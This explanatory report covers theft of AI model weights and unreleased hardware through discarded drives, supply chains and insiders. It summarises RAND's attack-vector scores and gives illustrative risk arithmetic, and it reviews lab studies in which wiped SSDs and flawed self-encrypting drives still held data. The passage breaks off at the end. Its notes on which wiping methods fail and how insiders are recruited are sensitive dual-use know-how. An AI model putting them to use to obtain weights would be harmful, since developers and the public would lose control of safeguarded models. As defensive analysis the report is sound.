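# Theft of AI Model Weights and Unreleased Hardware through Data Center Waste, Supply Chains and Insiders

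## Model weights, unreleased hardware and the ways they can leave a data center

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which is made of many layers of small processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights are useless at the start of training. The developer then runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers stored in ordinary files. Anyone who has the files, enough of the right chips and the model's architecture (the plan of the layers, which fixes where each number goes) can run the model.

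Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning customers send in text and get text back but never receive the weights. Stealing weights means getting the files anyway. This differs from distillation, which *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes as an outsider querying a model many times and training a cheaper imitation on the answers, without obtaining the weights.

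### Why a copy is worth stealing

Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Running a copy costs far less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), explains that reproducing the weights takes everything used to make the original, including the computing power, the training data and the developer's own methods, while using stolen weights takes only the architecture and enough computing power to generate answers. RAND put the cost of generating answers at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for the models of that time. The architecture is also hard to keep secret, since many employees need to know it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the files.

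A thief also gets a freer model than any customer does. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they can monitor what users ask. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, called the loss of these safeguards much costlier than the loss of the intellectual property, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. States are the thieves that worry specialists most. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field most needs, a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets came first in importance. (Three of the authors work for a company that sells AI security testing, though this particular item is not something it sells.)

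A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot disable stolen model weights. The original files also stay in place, so nothing is visibly missing. The closest evidence comes from models that developers have published deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a hosting site can take such a model down, but everyone who has already downloaded it keeps a working copy. A stolen copy does lose value over time. The same report puts the lead of closed models over the best downloadable ones at under a year, so a thief who wants only a commercial edge gains one that lasts months. That is less reassuring if the stolen model can do something dangerous that no public model can. As of December 2025, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed.

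Weights are in one respect easier to guard than the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a training technique is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a developer can isolate weights as a single digital object. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights. RAND argued that the size of the files also makes copying easier to notice or prevent. This is a good argument for networks, where a monitor can count the outgoing bytes, but it is much weaker for a drive that leaves the building in a box.

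### How large the files are

The size of a model on disk follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are a model's learned numbers, and the space each one takes up depends on how precisely the developer stores it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 2 TB at 16 bits.

The formula comes close to the actual size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), and *Kimi K3, previewed* (hfviewer, 2026) lists a 4-bit format for the weights, which is half a byte each. The formula therefore gives 1.4 TB, and the download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Formats of this kind store scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers, and developers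 usually keep some layers at higher precision, which would account for the difference.

The DGX B300, a current AI server from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has eight 3.84 TB drives for cached data. Each drive could hold two copies of Kimi K3.

Training produces larger files. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during or after training so that a crash doesn't force them to restart a run of several weeks. To resume training exactly, a checkpoint has to include more than the weights. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints faster, describes a common setup that uses 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 more for a 32-bit master copy and two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps for every parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 14 TB, which would take up most of the space on four of those NVIDIA drives.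 *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with checkpoints at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

A thief who only wants to run the model needs just one-seventh of this data. The other six-sevenths is useful for continuing the training, since a run that resumes without the averages can become unstable. There are also many checkpoints to steal, because researchers typically save one every few hundred steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025). A checkpoint from late in a run is nearly as good as the last one.

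### Where the copies sit

A model that would fit on one drive may still be spread over many. In a draft guideline that the US standards agency NIST released for comment in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone of an AI data center. Object storage keeps each file as a unit with an identifier and can grow to exabytes (millions of terabytes). Such systems generally cut big files into pieces and spread them over many drives, so a single stolen drive would yield only a fragment. The training methods in *TierCheck* also split the training state, and in some versions the weights, across many accelerators (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic). If each machine saves its own share locally, its drives hold a slice that cannot be run on its own.

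Servers that answer users' requests are the more worrying case. They need fast access to the whole model, and operators may keep a full copy on the local drives to avoid fetching terabytes over the network at every restart. On a DGX B300, that copy might be on one cache drive or spread across all eight, depending on the setup. NVIDIA lists these as self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store with a key kept in the drive itself. This protects a stolen drive only if the operator has also set a lock on it. The two smaller boot drives rely on software encryption, which the operator has to turn on.

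While the model runs, the weights are also in the accelerators' memory. The DGX B300 has 2.3 TB, enough to hold all of Kimi K3. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from attackers who can reach the hardware, notes that standard software puts the weights in large unbroken blocks and leaves them there while the model is in service. The weights also cross the link between the main processor and the accelerator unencrypted. This memory loses its contents without power, so an accelerator in storage is a much smaller risk than a stored drive.

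Copies of the weights outside the main store are easy to forget, and even strong protection of the main store doesn't cover them. Companies keep backups, some train one model across several data centers, and some share models with outside parties. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to scale this back. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one of 38 attack vectors.

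### What unreleased hardware gives away

Unreleased chips and servers can also reveal secrets. An engineering sample, a working chip or board that the maker builds for testing, lets a competitor or a foreign state directly inspect the chip's size, the amount of memory around it and how the parts connect. If the sample runs, whoever obtains it can also measure its speed and power use and learn what the next generation will do before the maker's customers know. Most of this information loses its value once the product goes on sale, unless the maker keeps the chip for its own use. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI developers and the companies that run models for them increasingly design their own chips, and a design that stays in-house can stay secret for years.

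Firmware, the low-level software inside a device, keeps its value for longer. It runs beneath the operating system with high privileges and remains when the operating system is reinstalled, so a flaw in it is very useful to an attacker. Someone who gets the firmware early has extra months to look for flaws in machines that will later hold model weights.

The risk from embedded keys varies by chip. Many chips contain a secret unique to the device, which they use to sign a statement of what the hardware is and what software it runs. This is called attestation. With that secret, an attacker could make a fake or altered machine pass as the genuine one. In a sound design, a stolen secret compromises only one device, and the maker's firmware-signing key is not stored on the chip. Pre-release samples often carry test keys that finished products reject, but they may also have debugging features that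 the maker later disables.

### One server from prototype to recycler

Many people handle a server in turn, and the secrets it holds change as it moves between them. The entries below are deduced from what the parts store, so they show what could leak at each stage but not how often leaks happen.

| Stage | Weights | Hardware secrets | Access credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Only if engineers test it with a real model | Yes | Test keys and passwords |
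| Factory | No | Yes, before release | Factory keys and default passwords |
| Transit to the site | No | Yes, before release | Factory keys and default passwords |
| Installation | From the first loading of a model | If unreleased or in-house | Yes, once staff configure it |
| Repair or warranty return | Yes, on drives | If unreleased or in-house | Yes |
| Retirement | Yes, until someone wipes the drives | In-house designs only | Yes, until someone resets it |
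| Recycler | Whatever earlier holders left | In-house designs only | Whatever earlier holders left |

The theft of a new server in transit exposes almost no secrets if the same product is already on sale. The thief gets expensive hardware and perhaps a default password. The danger at that stage is tampering. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers, including states, target components in the supply chain to install backdoors. A tampered server could leak weights after it goes into service.

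The credentials column matters because a password or network key can give access to weights on other machines. One place these are stored is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so wiping the server's drives does not clear it. In the DGX B300, NVIDIA has put this controller on a replaceable module, which is convenient for technicians but also means the part with the login details can be sent to a repair shop without the rest of the server.

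Repair probably deserves more attention than retirement because it happens all the time. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures in AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly, so parts are constantly leaving machines that held weights until they broke. Drives are especially difficult to handle. A drive that no longer responds cannot carry out an erase command, even though its memory chips may still hold the data, and a warranty may require the customer to send it back.

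### RAND's scales of attackers and defenses

How much protection all this needs depends on who is trying. RAND's operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, sort defenses by which of those attacks they should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions, which come down to this:

| Level | Attackers (OC) | Resources up to roughly | Defense (SL) |
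|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely stops OC1 |
| 2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely stops most of OC2 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Likely stops OC3 |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million | Likely stops most of OC4 |
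| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most of OC5 |

RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest level, saying only that protection is plausible. Level 3 groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems.

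The scale also fits discarded equipment poorly, because luck can replace resources. Someone with only an OC1 budget can obtain a model by buying a used drive that still holds a readable copy, however good the company's network defenses are.

Companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well below the rest.

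## Expert estimates of how weights could be stolen through waste, suppliers and staff

RAND's security levels are based on a table of expert estimates. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) scored how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the weights). They generally put a defense into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above the minimum on the attack that the defense stops. The scores therefore partly determine how early a company should start protecting, say, its old drives.

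### How RAND produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. No group was specifically for people who repair, wipe or recycle equipment, though some of the experts may have known that work.

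The researchers compiled the list of vectors from published sources and the experts' suggestions. They usually required a documented case of someone using a vector successfully against a real system. They also included some vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and some that several experts vouched for based on cases that aren't public. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, one of which is human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, coercion or deception of people.

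Experts gave first estimates, then commented on the tentative combined scores, and finally argued about them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final figure is a rough consensus, not a calculated average. The researchers set aside expert claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. That is sensible, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them, since nobody keeps a record of attacks that failed or were never tried.

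A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. This is the probability that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if several more steps remain. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defenses, except when they scored attacks on a particular defense, where they assumed that the defense was in place. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI developers were well past SL1 by May 2025, so the scores probably overstate the risk to them.

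The OC3 column covers both crime syndicates and insiders. RAND scored whichever member of the class is best at each attack, so a score of 4 may describe a criminal gang in one row and an employee in the next.

All the scores date from mid-2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors that they expected to change very rapidly, including phishing and similar tricks, password guessing and attacks specific to AI. They did not mark any vectors involving physical access, suppliers or the recruitment of staff, which is some reason to think those scores have aged better.

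### The scores for waste, suppliers and staff

These are the scores that Nevo and colleagues gave the most relevant vectors:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access (includes waste disposal) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating physical hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
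| Services and equipment from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors who can reach sensitive data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Waste disposal has no score of its own. Nevo and colleagues cover it in two sentences under direct physical access, where they call storage devices thrown away without wiping or destruction "an easy and low-risk opportunity". Amateurs nonetheless score only 1 in that row, probably because it groups very different acts. Its two examples are a mechanic who allegedly carried malware into an Iranian nuclear facility and false janitors who installed devices to record keystrokes at a London bank. Buying a used drive takes less nerve and skill than either, and the experts who gave amateurs a 1 were probably picturing a break-in.

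This matters because the scores help determine which defenses each security level includes. Under the rule for placing defenses, a company need not guard against direct physical access until SL3, the first level whose attackers score above 1. RAND did put guards and locked data centers at lower levels, but for other reasons. The summary of SL2 defenses calls for shredding printed documents but does not mention drives. SL3 adds a US government standard, NIST SP 800-171, that requires organizations to wipe or destroy storage media before disposal.

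A discarded drive fits better in the row for additional, less secure copies, the only one in the table where amateurs score above 1. Nevo and colleagues include backups and researchers' working copies, which a company makes on purpose but may protect badly, as well as checkpoints left over from training and temporary copies that someone forgot to delete. Their examples include companies that failed to destroy old hard drives and a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted USB stick with security plans in the street. A readable drive thrown in the trash could therefore score a 1 or a 2 for an amateur, depending on the row.

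Devices in other locations are mainly laptops and phones in homes, hotels and airports. States have an advantage because border officials can demand to inspect a device, which helps explain the 4 and 5 on the right of that row. For weights, the risk depends on whether anyone keeps them on a laptop, which SL2 forbids.

Defeating hardware protections has the lowest scores in the table, but this row cannot be compared directly with the others because the experts assumed that the target had devices built to resist tampering, such as the security modules that guard encryption keys. Even so, the most capable states get a 3, which means roughly even odds, a serious risk for any company that relies on such a device against them.

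For suppliers, the evidence comes largely from software and online services. The row for services and equipment covers tampered hardware, but many of its examples are cases such as SolarWinds, in which attackers spread malware through a software supplier's product. The vendors that Nevo and colleagues describe include code-hosting services and consultants who configure servers. A repair depot or recycler that receives drives with data still on them also fits the definition, but Nevo and colleagues don't mention either. The vendor row is also the lower of the two rows at every level above OC1, and the experts probably weren't thinking of failed drives when they scored it.

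### Why recruiting staff scores so high

The estimates for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a crime syndicate. Nevo and colleagues think people overestimate how hard recruitment is because they imagine a spy openly asking a loyal employee to betray the company. A recruiter can instead pretend to be someone else and invent a purpose that the employee would support. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be slowing it down. The employee may not even realize that a payment is a bribe. The false identity also lowers the recruiter's risk, because an employee who reports the approach cannot say who was behind it.

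It is stranger that amateurs and lone professionals still get a 1 for extortion, since even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten violence, according to the accompanying text. The report does not explain the score. The experts may have thought that such people could threaten an engineer but would not know how to use the engineer to get the weights. They may also have doubted that a lone criminal would take the risk, since willingness is part of the score.

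Planted candidates are people whom an adversary trains and supports before they apply for a job. This is expensive, so OC1 to OC3 all score 1. A state that does it regularly can spread the cost, because the same agent could be a strong applicant at many companies. The score therefore rises to 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

The examples behind these rows show that the methods work, but many come from governments. They include American officials who spied for Cuba and Russia, and Soviet agents inside British intelligence and an Israeli research institute. These cases are weak evidence of how often an engineer at an AI company would accept a bribe. The scoring rule also counts recruitment as a success, even though the recruited employee must still get the weights out.

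### Where the experts disagreed

According to RAND, experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Eight of the nine rows above, all except the one for extra copies, fall into those disputed categories. The experts also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, so the least settled estimates are in the lower right of the table, along with most of the high scores. Each cell gives a single number with no range, so readers can't tell whether a 4 reflects agreement or the midpoint of widely differing estimates.

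The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that protecting against them deserves a lot of effort. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, are allowed to access them, but others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Small inconsistencies also show how rough the exercise was. Nevo and colleagues write in their summary that about a dozen vectors are likely infeasible for anyone but a state, but in their chapter on the scores they put the number at eight. Counting the rows with a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and a higher score after that gives nine.

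A 1 should not be read as safe in any case. It covers one attempt by one attacker, and repeated attempts add up. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, the middle of the band for a score of 1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because they face the same defenses, so the true figure could be well below 65%. More attempts still raise the chance that one succeeds, and RAND makes the same point without the formula.

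### A discarded drive as a chain of conditions

The scores are too coarse for waste, where a company may discard thousands of drives and each has only a small chance of causing a loss. It helps to break the event into parts. For a discarded drive to expose a model, four conditions have to hold:

1. The drive held weights when it left service.
2. The weights were whole, or whoever got the drive could complete them.
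3. The data was still readable, with neither wiping nor encryption in the way.
4. Someone recognized the files and could use or sell them.

The probability of exposure is the product of the four, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(exposure) = P(held weights) × P(complete) × P(readable) × P(recognized)

The table below compares a drive from a training machine, which typically holds one slice of a checkpoint, with a drive from an inference server, which answers users' requests and may hold a full copy. All the numbers are illustrative, not measurements or expert estimates.

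| Condition (illustrative numbers) | Training drive, random buyer | Inference drive, random buyer | Inference drive, buyer hunting for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held weights | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Whole or can be completed | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Readable | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recognized | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All four | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

The inference drive is 50 times as risky as the training drive, only because of the second condition. The inference drive gets 50% on that condition rather than 100% because some operators spread the model across all of a server's drives. The risk is another 20 times higher if the buyer is looking for weights and knows whose equipment is on sale. An insider who picks the drive could make every condition certain except readability, which would leave a 1 in 20 chance of success. An insider who also has the decryption key faces no obstacle.

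All three results in the table, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50, would score a 1 on RAND's scale. For a company that retires 1,000 drives a year, the lowest would mean one loss every 50 years on average, and the highest would mean one every few weeks.

The training drive's low figure depends on the slices ending up in different places. If a company retires a whole cluster at once and the recycler sells it as a single lot, one buyer may get every slice, which removes most of the protection. A thief may not need every slice. Nevo and colleagues suggest that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each word passes through only a few of many specialized parts. They were discussing limits on network traffic, where a thief can choose which weights to take, but the training software determines what is on a discarded drive,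 and that slice may lack layers the model needs to run.

Failures also tend to come in groups. If 1,000 inference drives each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a copy, the average is one exposed copy. If the drives fail independently, the chance of at least one exposure is about 63%. But if the 5% for readability means a 5% chance that someone set up the whole batch wrongly, for example by never turning on the drives' locks, then there is a 95% chance that nothing leaks and a 5% chance that around 20 copies are exposed. The average is the same, but a company whose drives fail together could go for many years without an incident and conclude that its process works.

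Encryption protects a discarded drive better than a machine in use. Nevo and colleagues warn that encryption isn't enough against someone with physical access, because an intruder can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. No legitimate user will unlock a drive that has gone to the recycler, so the thief has to find the key elsewhere or defeat the encryption.

### What later studies add

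RAND also published a study in 2026 on the theft of algorithmic insights, the training techniques and design knowledge behind the models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, 38 of which they say carry over from the earlier work. They consulted 20 experts in 2025, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely. This group was better suited to the present question, with three specialists in human intelligence, three in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks. It still had nobody listed as an expert in equipment disposal.

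Two of the study's changes bear directly on waste. It now treats the removal of devices and storage as a separate vector from direct physical access, and it puts hardware disposal procedures at its second security level, among measures it describes as industry best practice. This placement reflects how easy it is to buy an old drive much better than the 2024 scoring did. One of the defenses at the fourth level is to replace hardware at short, fixed intervals, which limits how long a compromised machine stays in service but also produces more old equipment to dispose of.

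The experts saw human intelligence operations as the biggest threat. They also rated several attack routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these rely on the defender's mistakes. Failing to wipe a drive is the same kind of mistake. The experts thought tampering with hardware in the supply chain would be much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, since it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

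These findings apply only partly to weights, since a former employee can remember a training technique but not a model. The scores also can't be compared with those from 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that they pooled experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score shows that many experts think an attack is feasible, but it isn't the probability that the attack will succeed.

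Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielded rooms, were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against states. Either side could be right, since intelligence officers may know of attacks that others have never seen, or may be used to budgets that no company has. The results of such a study therefore depend on which experts the researchers invite.

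Two other documents cover data centers more directly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that American AI data centers are exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage, partly because they depend on components made in China. It too relies heavily on accounts from insiders and security specialists, and it gives no failure rates. The draft guideline NIST SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, mentions tampering with components as a threat but leaves supply chain security and personnel out of its scope, so operators would still need other guidance for their repair firms, recyclers and staff.

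### How much weight the estimates can bear

Expert judgment is good evidence that a route exists. Most of RAND's vectors are supported by real cases, and the government specialists could also draw on incidents that will never be public. RAND reports that many national security experts said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never been disclosed. Counting only public incidents would therefore underestimate what states can do, and asking people who know about the undisclosed attacks is one of the few ways to correct for this.

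The same secrecy makes the numbers almost impossible to check. Weather forecasters improve over the years because they find out the next day whether it rained, but experts who give a bribery attempt at an AI company a 70% chance of success get no such feedback. The experts also saw one another's views before the scores were final. This can correct errors, but it can also pull people toward numbers already given, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 32 independent judgments would be.

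The scores could be too high or too low. The imagined victim's weak defenses and the generous definition of success inflate them as estimates of actual theft from a leading developer, but unknown methods and undetected attacks pull them down, and RAND considers underestimation plausible. The order of the scores within a row is more reliable than their size. States can almost certainly do more than amateurs, but the difference between a 3 and a 4 for vendors could easily disappear with another panel.

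A company can assess the risk from waste by checking its own retired drives instead of relying on a panel. It can look up which drives held weights and how much of a model each one held, then test a sample of wiped drives to see what is still readable. These measurements would replace three of the four illustrative numbers. The fourth, the chance that a buyer would recognize the files, would still have to be estimated, but it matters very little if the data is unreadable.

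## Laboratory tests of what wiped drives and powered-off memory retain

A discarded drive can expose a model only if someone can still read the data, and the earlier example assumed a 5% chance of that. To test whether data survives wiping, researchers have wiped drives, taken them apart and read the memory chips directly. They mostly used consumer drives and test data, so their failure rates don't carry over to an AI company's servers. But server drives use the same kind of memory, so wiping can probably fail on them in the same ways.

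### Why deleted data survives

When a file is deleted, the operating system often removes only the record of its location and leaves the contents in place, as Diesburg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2015) explain in *Is Your Data Gone?*. A quick format does much the same to a whole drive. They cite an earlier finding that the format command in MS-DOS, an old Microsoft operating system, overwrote only 0.1% of the data. Ordinary recovery software can often restore the rest.

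Overwriting an entire magnetic disk is an effective way to erase it, because each address corresponds to a fixed spot on the disk and writing zeros to that address replaces the data there. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten disk. However, overwriting can miss damaged areas the disk has stopped using.

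Solid-state drives (SSDs), such as those in the DGX B300, hold data as electric charge in flash memory cells and cannot overwrite it in place. A drive writes data in pages, typically 16 KB each in current chips, but can erase it only in blocks of hundreds of pages. When the server changes a file, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version to an empty page, updates its map of addresses and marks the old page as invalid. The old data stays in the cells until the controller erases that block, which may be much later.

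Drives also have spare capacity that the server cannot address, which came to between 6% and 25% of the advertised size in the SSDs that Wei and colleagues tested. When they wrote 1,000 small files to one drive and then read its chips, they found up to 16 stale copies of some files. At the same ratios, one of the 3.84 TB cache drives in a DGX B300 would have between 230 and 960 GB of spare capacity. A single complete overwrite could leave roughly that much old data behind at most, which is less than the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 but still a large part of a model.

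Modern operating systems use a command called TRIM to mark data that a drive no longer needs to keep, but the drive's controller determines when that data is erased. Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023), in *SSD Forensic*, deleted files from small, older drives with TRIM switched on, then copied the drives after one minute, one hour and 12 hours. They recovered none of 115 files intact from a Micron drive. From a SanDisk drive of the same size, they recovered 16 of 70 files of up to 100 MB, 22 of 30 between 100 MB and 2 GB, and 8 of 10 between 2 and 5 GB. Model weights come in large files, so the higher survival rate of large files is a concern, but it could be specific to that drive.

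### Tests of whole-drive and single-file wiping

Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognizable pattern, wiped them, then took them apart and searched the chips for any remaining trace of the pattern.

| Wiping method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | 12 drives, 8 of which had the command | 4 worked, 3 failed, 1 encrypted its data and was impossible to check |
| Overwriting the whole drive | 8 drives without encryption | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of the data after 20 |
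| Overwriting a single file | 13 published methods | All failed, and the worst runs left between 4% and 75% of the file on SSDs |
| Overwriting free space 100 times | One SSD | 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained |
| Degaussing (a strong magnetic field) | 7 flash chips | All the data remained |

The built-in erase command failed on three drives. Two of them erased only the first address unless they had recently restarted, but they returned an error. The third failure was worse because the drive returned a success message with all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system. An operator who kept only the log of the erase command would have recorded that drive as clean.

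The four successes are slightly less certain than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues say that three of these drives encrypted their data, and that this prevented them from judging whether overwriting worked. They don't explain how they could still confirm that the erase command worked on those drives, but it may be because the chips came back blank.

The team's equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and take moderate technical skill. That is within the budget RAND assumes for amateurs, though they may lack the skill. Current drives are harder to read this way because they scramble data before storing it, and many encrypt it too.

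For an AI company, the single-file results may matter more than the whole-drive ones. An operator who replaces the model on an inference server will normally delete or overwrite the old files and keep the server running. If a drive fails the following week and goes back to the manufacturer, it could still hold much of the old model, even if the operator overwrote the files.

Wei and colleagues proposed a remedy called scrubbing, in which the controller writes zeros over the old page, filling its cells with charge, instead of waiting to erase the block. Nine years later, in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage* (2020), Hasan and Ray recovered some or all of the data from scrubbed chips, because the exact amount of charge in a cell can still reflect its earlier value. Scrubbing can also corrupt neighboring pages. *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash* (2025) proposes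 a gentler version, PULSE, to limit that damage.

### Newer drives and the traces left by erasure

Most current server drives use NVMe, an interface designed for flash, whose Sanitize command covers the whole drive. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, write that the command affects everything that is, was or could be user data, which should include the spare capacity and the stale copies. The drive also blocks normal reads and writes until the operation ends. This design is much better than the one Wei and colleagues tested, but it still depends on each manufacturer implementing the command correctly, and there seems to be little public evidence from NVMe drives that researchers have sanitized and then dismantled.

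Even a drive's owner used to have difficulty checking whether a wipe had worked. Erasing the flash or destroying its encryption key can spoil the error-correcting codes that the drive uses to read its own memory, so attempts to read the erased areas fail. A talk published by SNIA (2024), a data storage industry association, describes a recent addition to the NVMe standard that lets the owner read the memory after sanitizing despite these errors. The drive may return different data each time, which stops customers from working out how reliable the chips are. The owner also still has to rely on the drive's own controller to read the memory.

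In a case from the Flash Memory Summit (2019), an industry conference, a client had erased a Samsung Galaxy phone with its own software, and a forensic copy taken through the normal interface contained only zeros. The investigators then read the flash chip directly and extracted databases and other data. The case involved one phone and unnamed software, so it is weak evidence of how often erasure fails, but it shows that a drive can still hold data when its normal interface returns only zeros. A company that wants to rely on a drive model's erasure therefore has to read the chips directly in a sample of those drives.

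Even a correct erasure may leave faint traces. *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (Buddhanoy, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, reports tests on modern chips whose cells are stacked in dozens of layers. Buddhanoy stored a picture, heated the chips to imitate aging, erased them with the standard command and then looked for small differences between cells that had held ones and cells that had held zeros. On a 176-layer chip, up to about 80% of the recovered bits matched the original. The figure was about 70% on 64-layer chips and 65% when each cell stored two bits instead of one.

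These percentages sound worse than they are, since guessing gets about half of the bits right. If the errors are random and ones and zeros are equally common, the useful information in each recovered bit is:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of bits that match. At 80% the result is 0.28, so a little over a quarter of the original information can be recovered from the chip. At 65% only 7% can be. A picture is still recognizable at that quality because viewers fill in the missing detail, but stored text came back badly corrupted. Weights would be worse affected. At an 80% match, the chance of getting all 16 bits of a 16-bit weight right is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, and a single wrong bit can make a number thousands of times too large. A model rebuilt from one such reading would almost certainly be useless. Combining readings from several drives that had held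 the same model might give better results, but Buddhanoy did not test this.

The 80% figure also required long aging. The heating was equivalent to nearly 20 years at room temperature by the dissertation's conversion, and four days of real storage at 25°C gave about 70%. Drives in servers run warm and would age faster. At 50°C, the same formula reduces the 20 years to roughly one. However, the data would have to stay in the same cells all that time, and a company that updates its models every few months would not leave it there.

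Buddhanoy's recovery tests used chips that stored one or two bits per cell, while many current drives store three or four. Denser cells leave less room between charge levels, so the traces are probably harder to read, but that is a guess. Repeatedly writing random data and erasing it is a fairly simple remedy. On one of the two main cell designs, no trace of the picture was visible after three extra rounds, and the other design needed fewer.

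The chips held unencrypted data. Buddhanoy argues that physical traces could matter even on an encrypted drive if the key later leaks, but that seems unlikely at these error rates. Drives usually encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, and a single wrong bit ruins the whole block on decryption. With 80% of bits correct, fewer than one block in a trillion would be intact. Encryption therefore protects well against faint traces, provided that the drive keeps the key from a thief.

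### Self-encrypting drives with faulty locks

A self-encrypting drive's encryption key is supposed to be impossible to obtain without the password. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) examined the firmware of nine models to check this. The three manufacturers it covered made roughly 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018.

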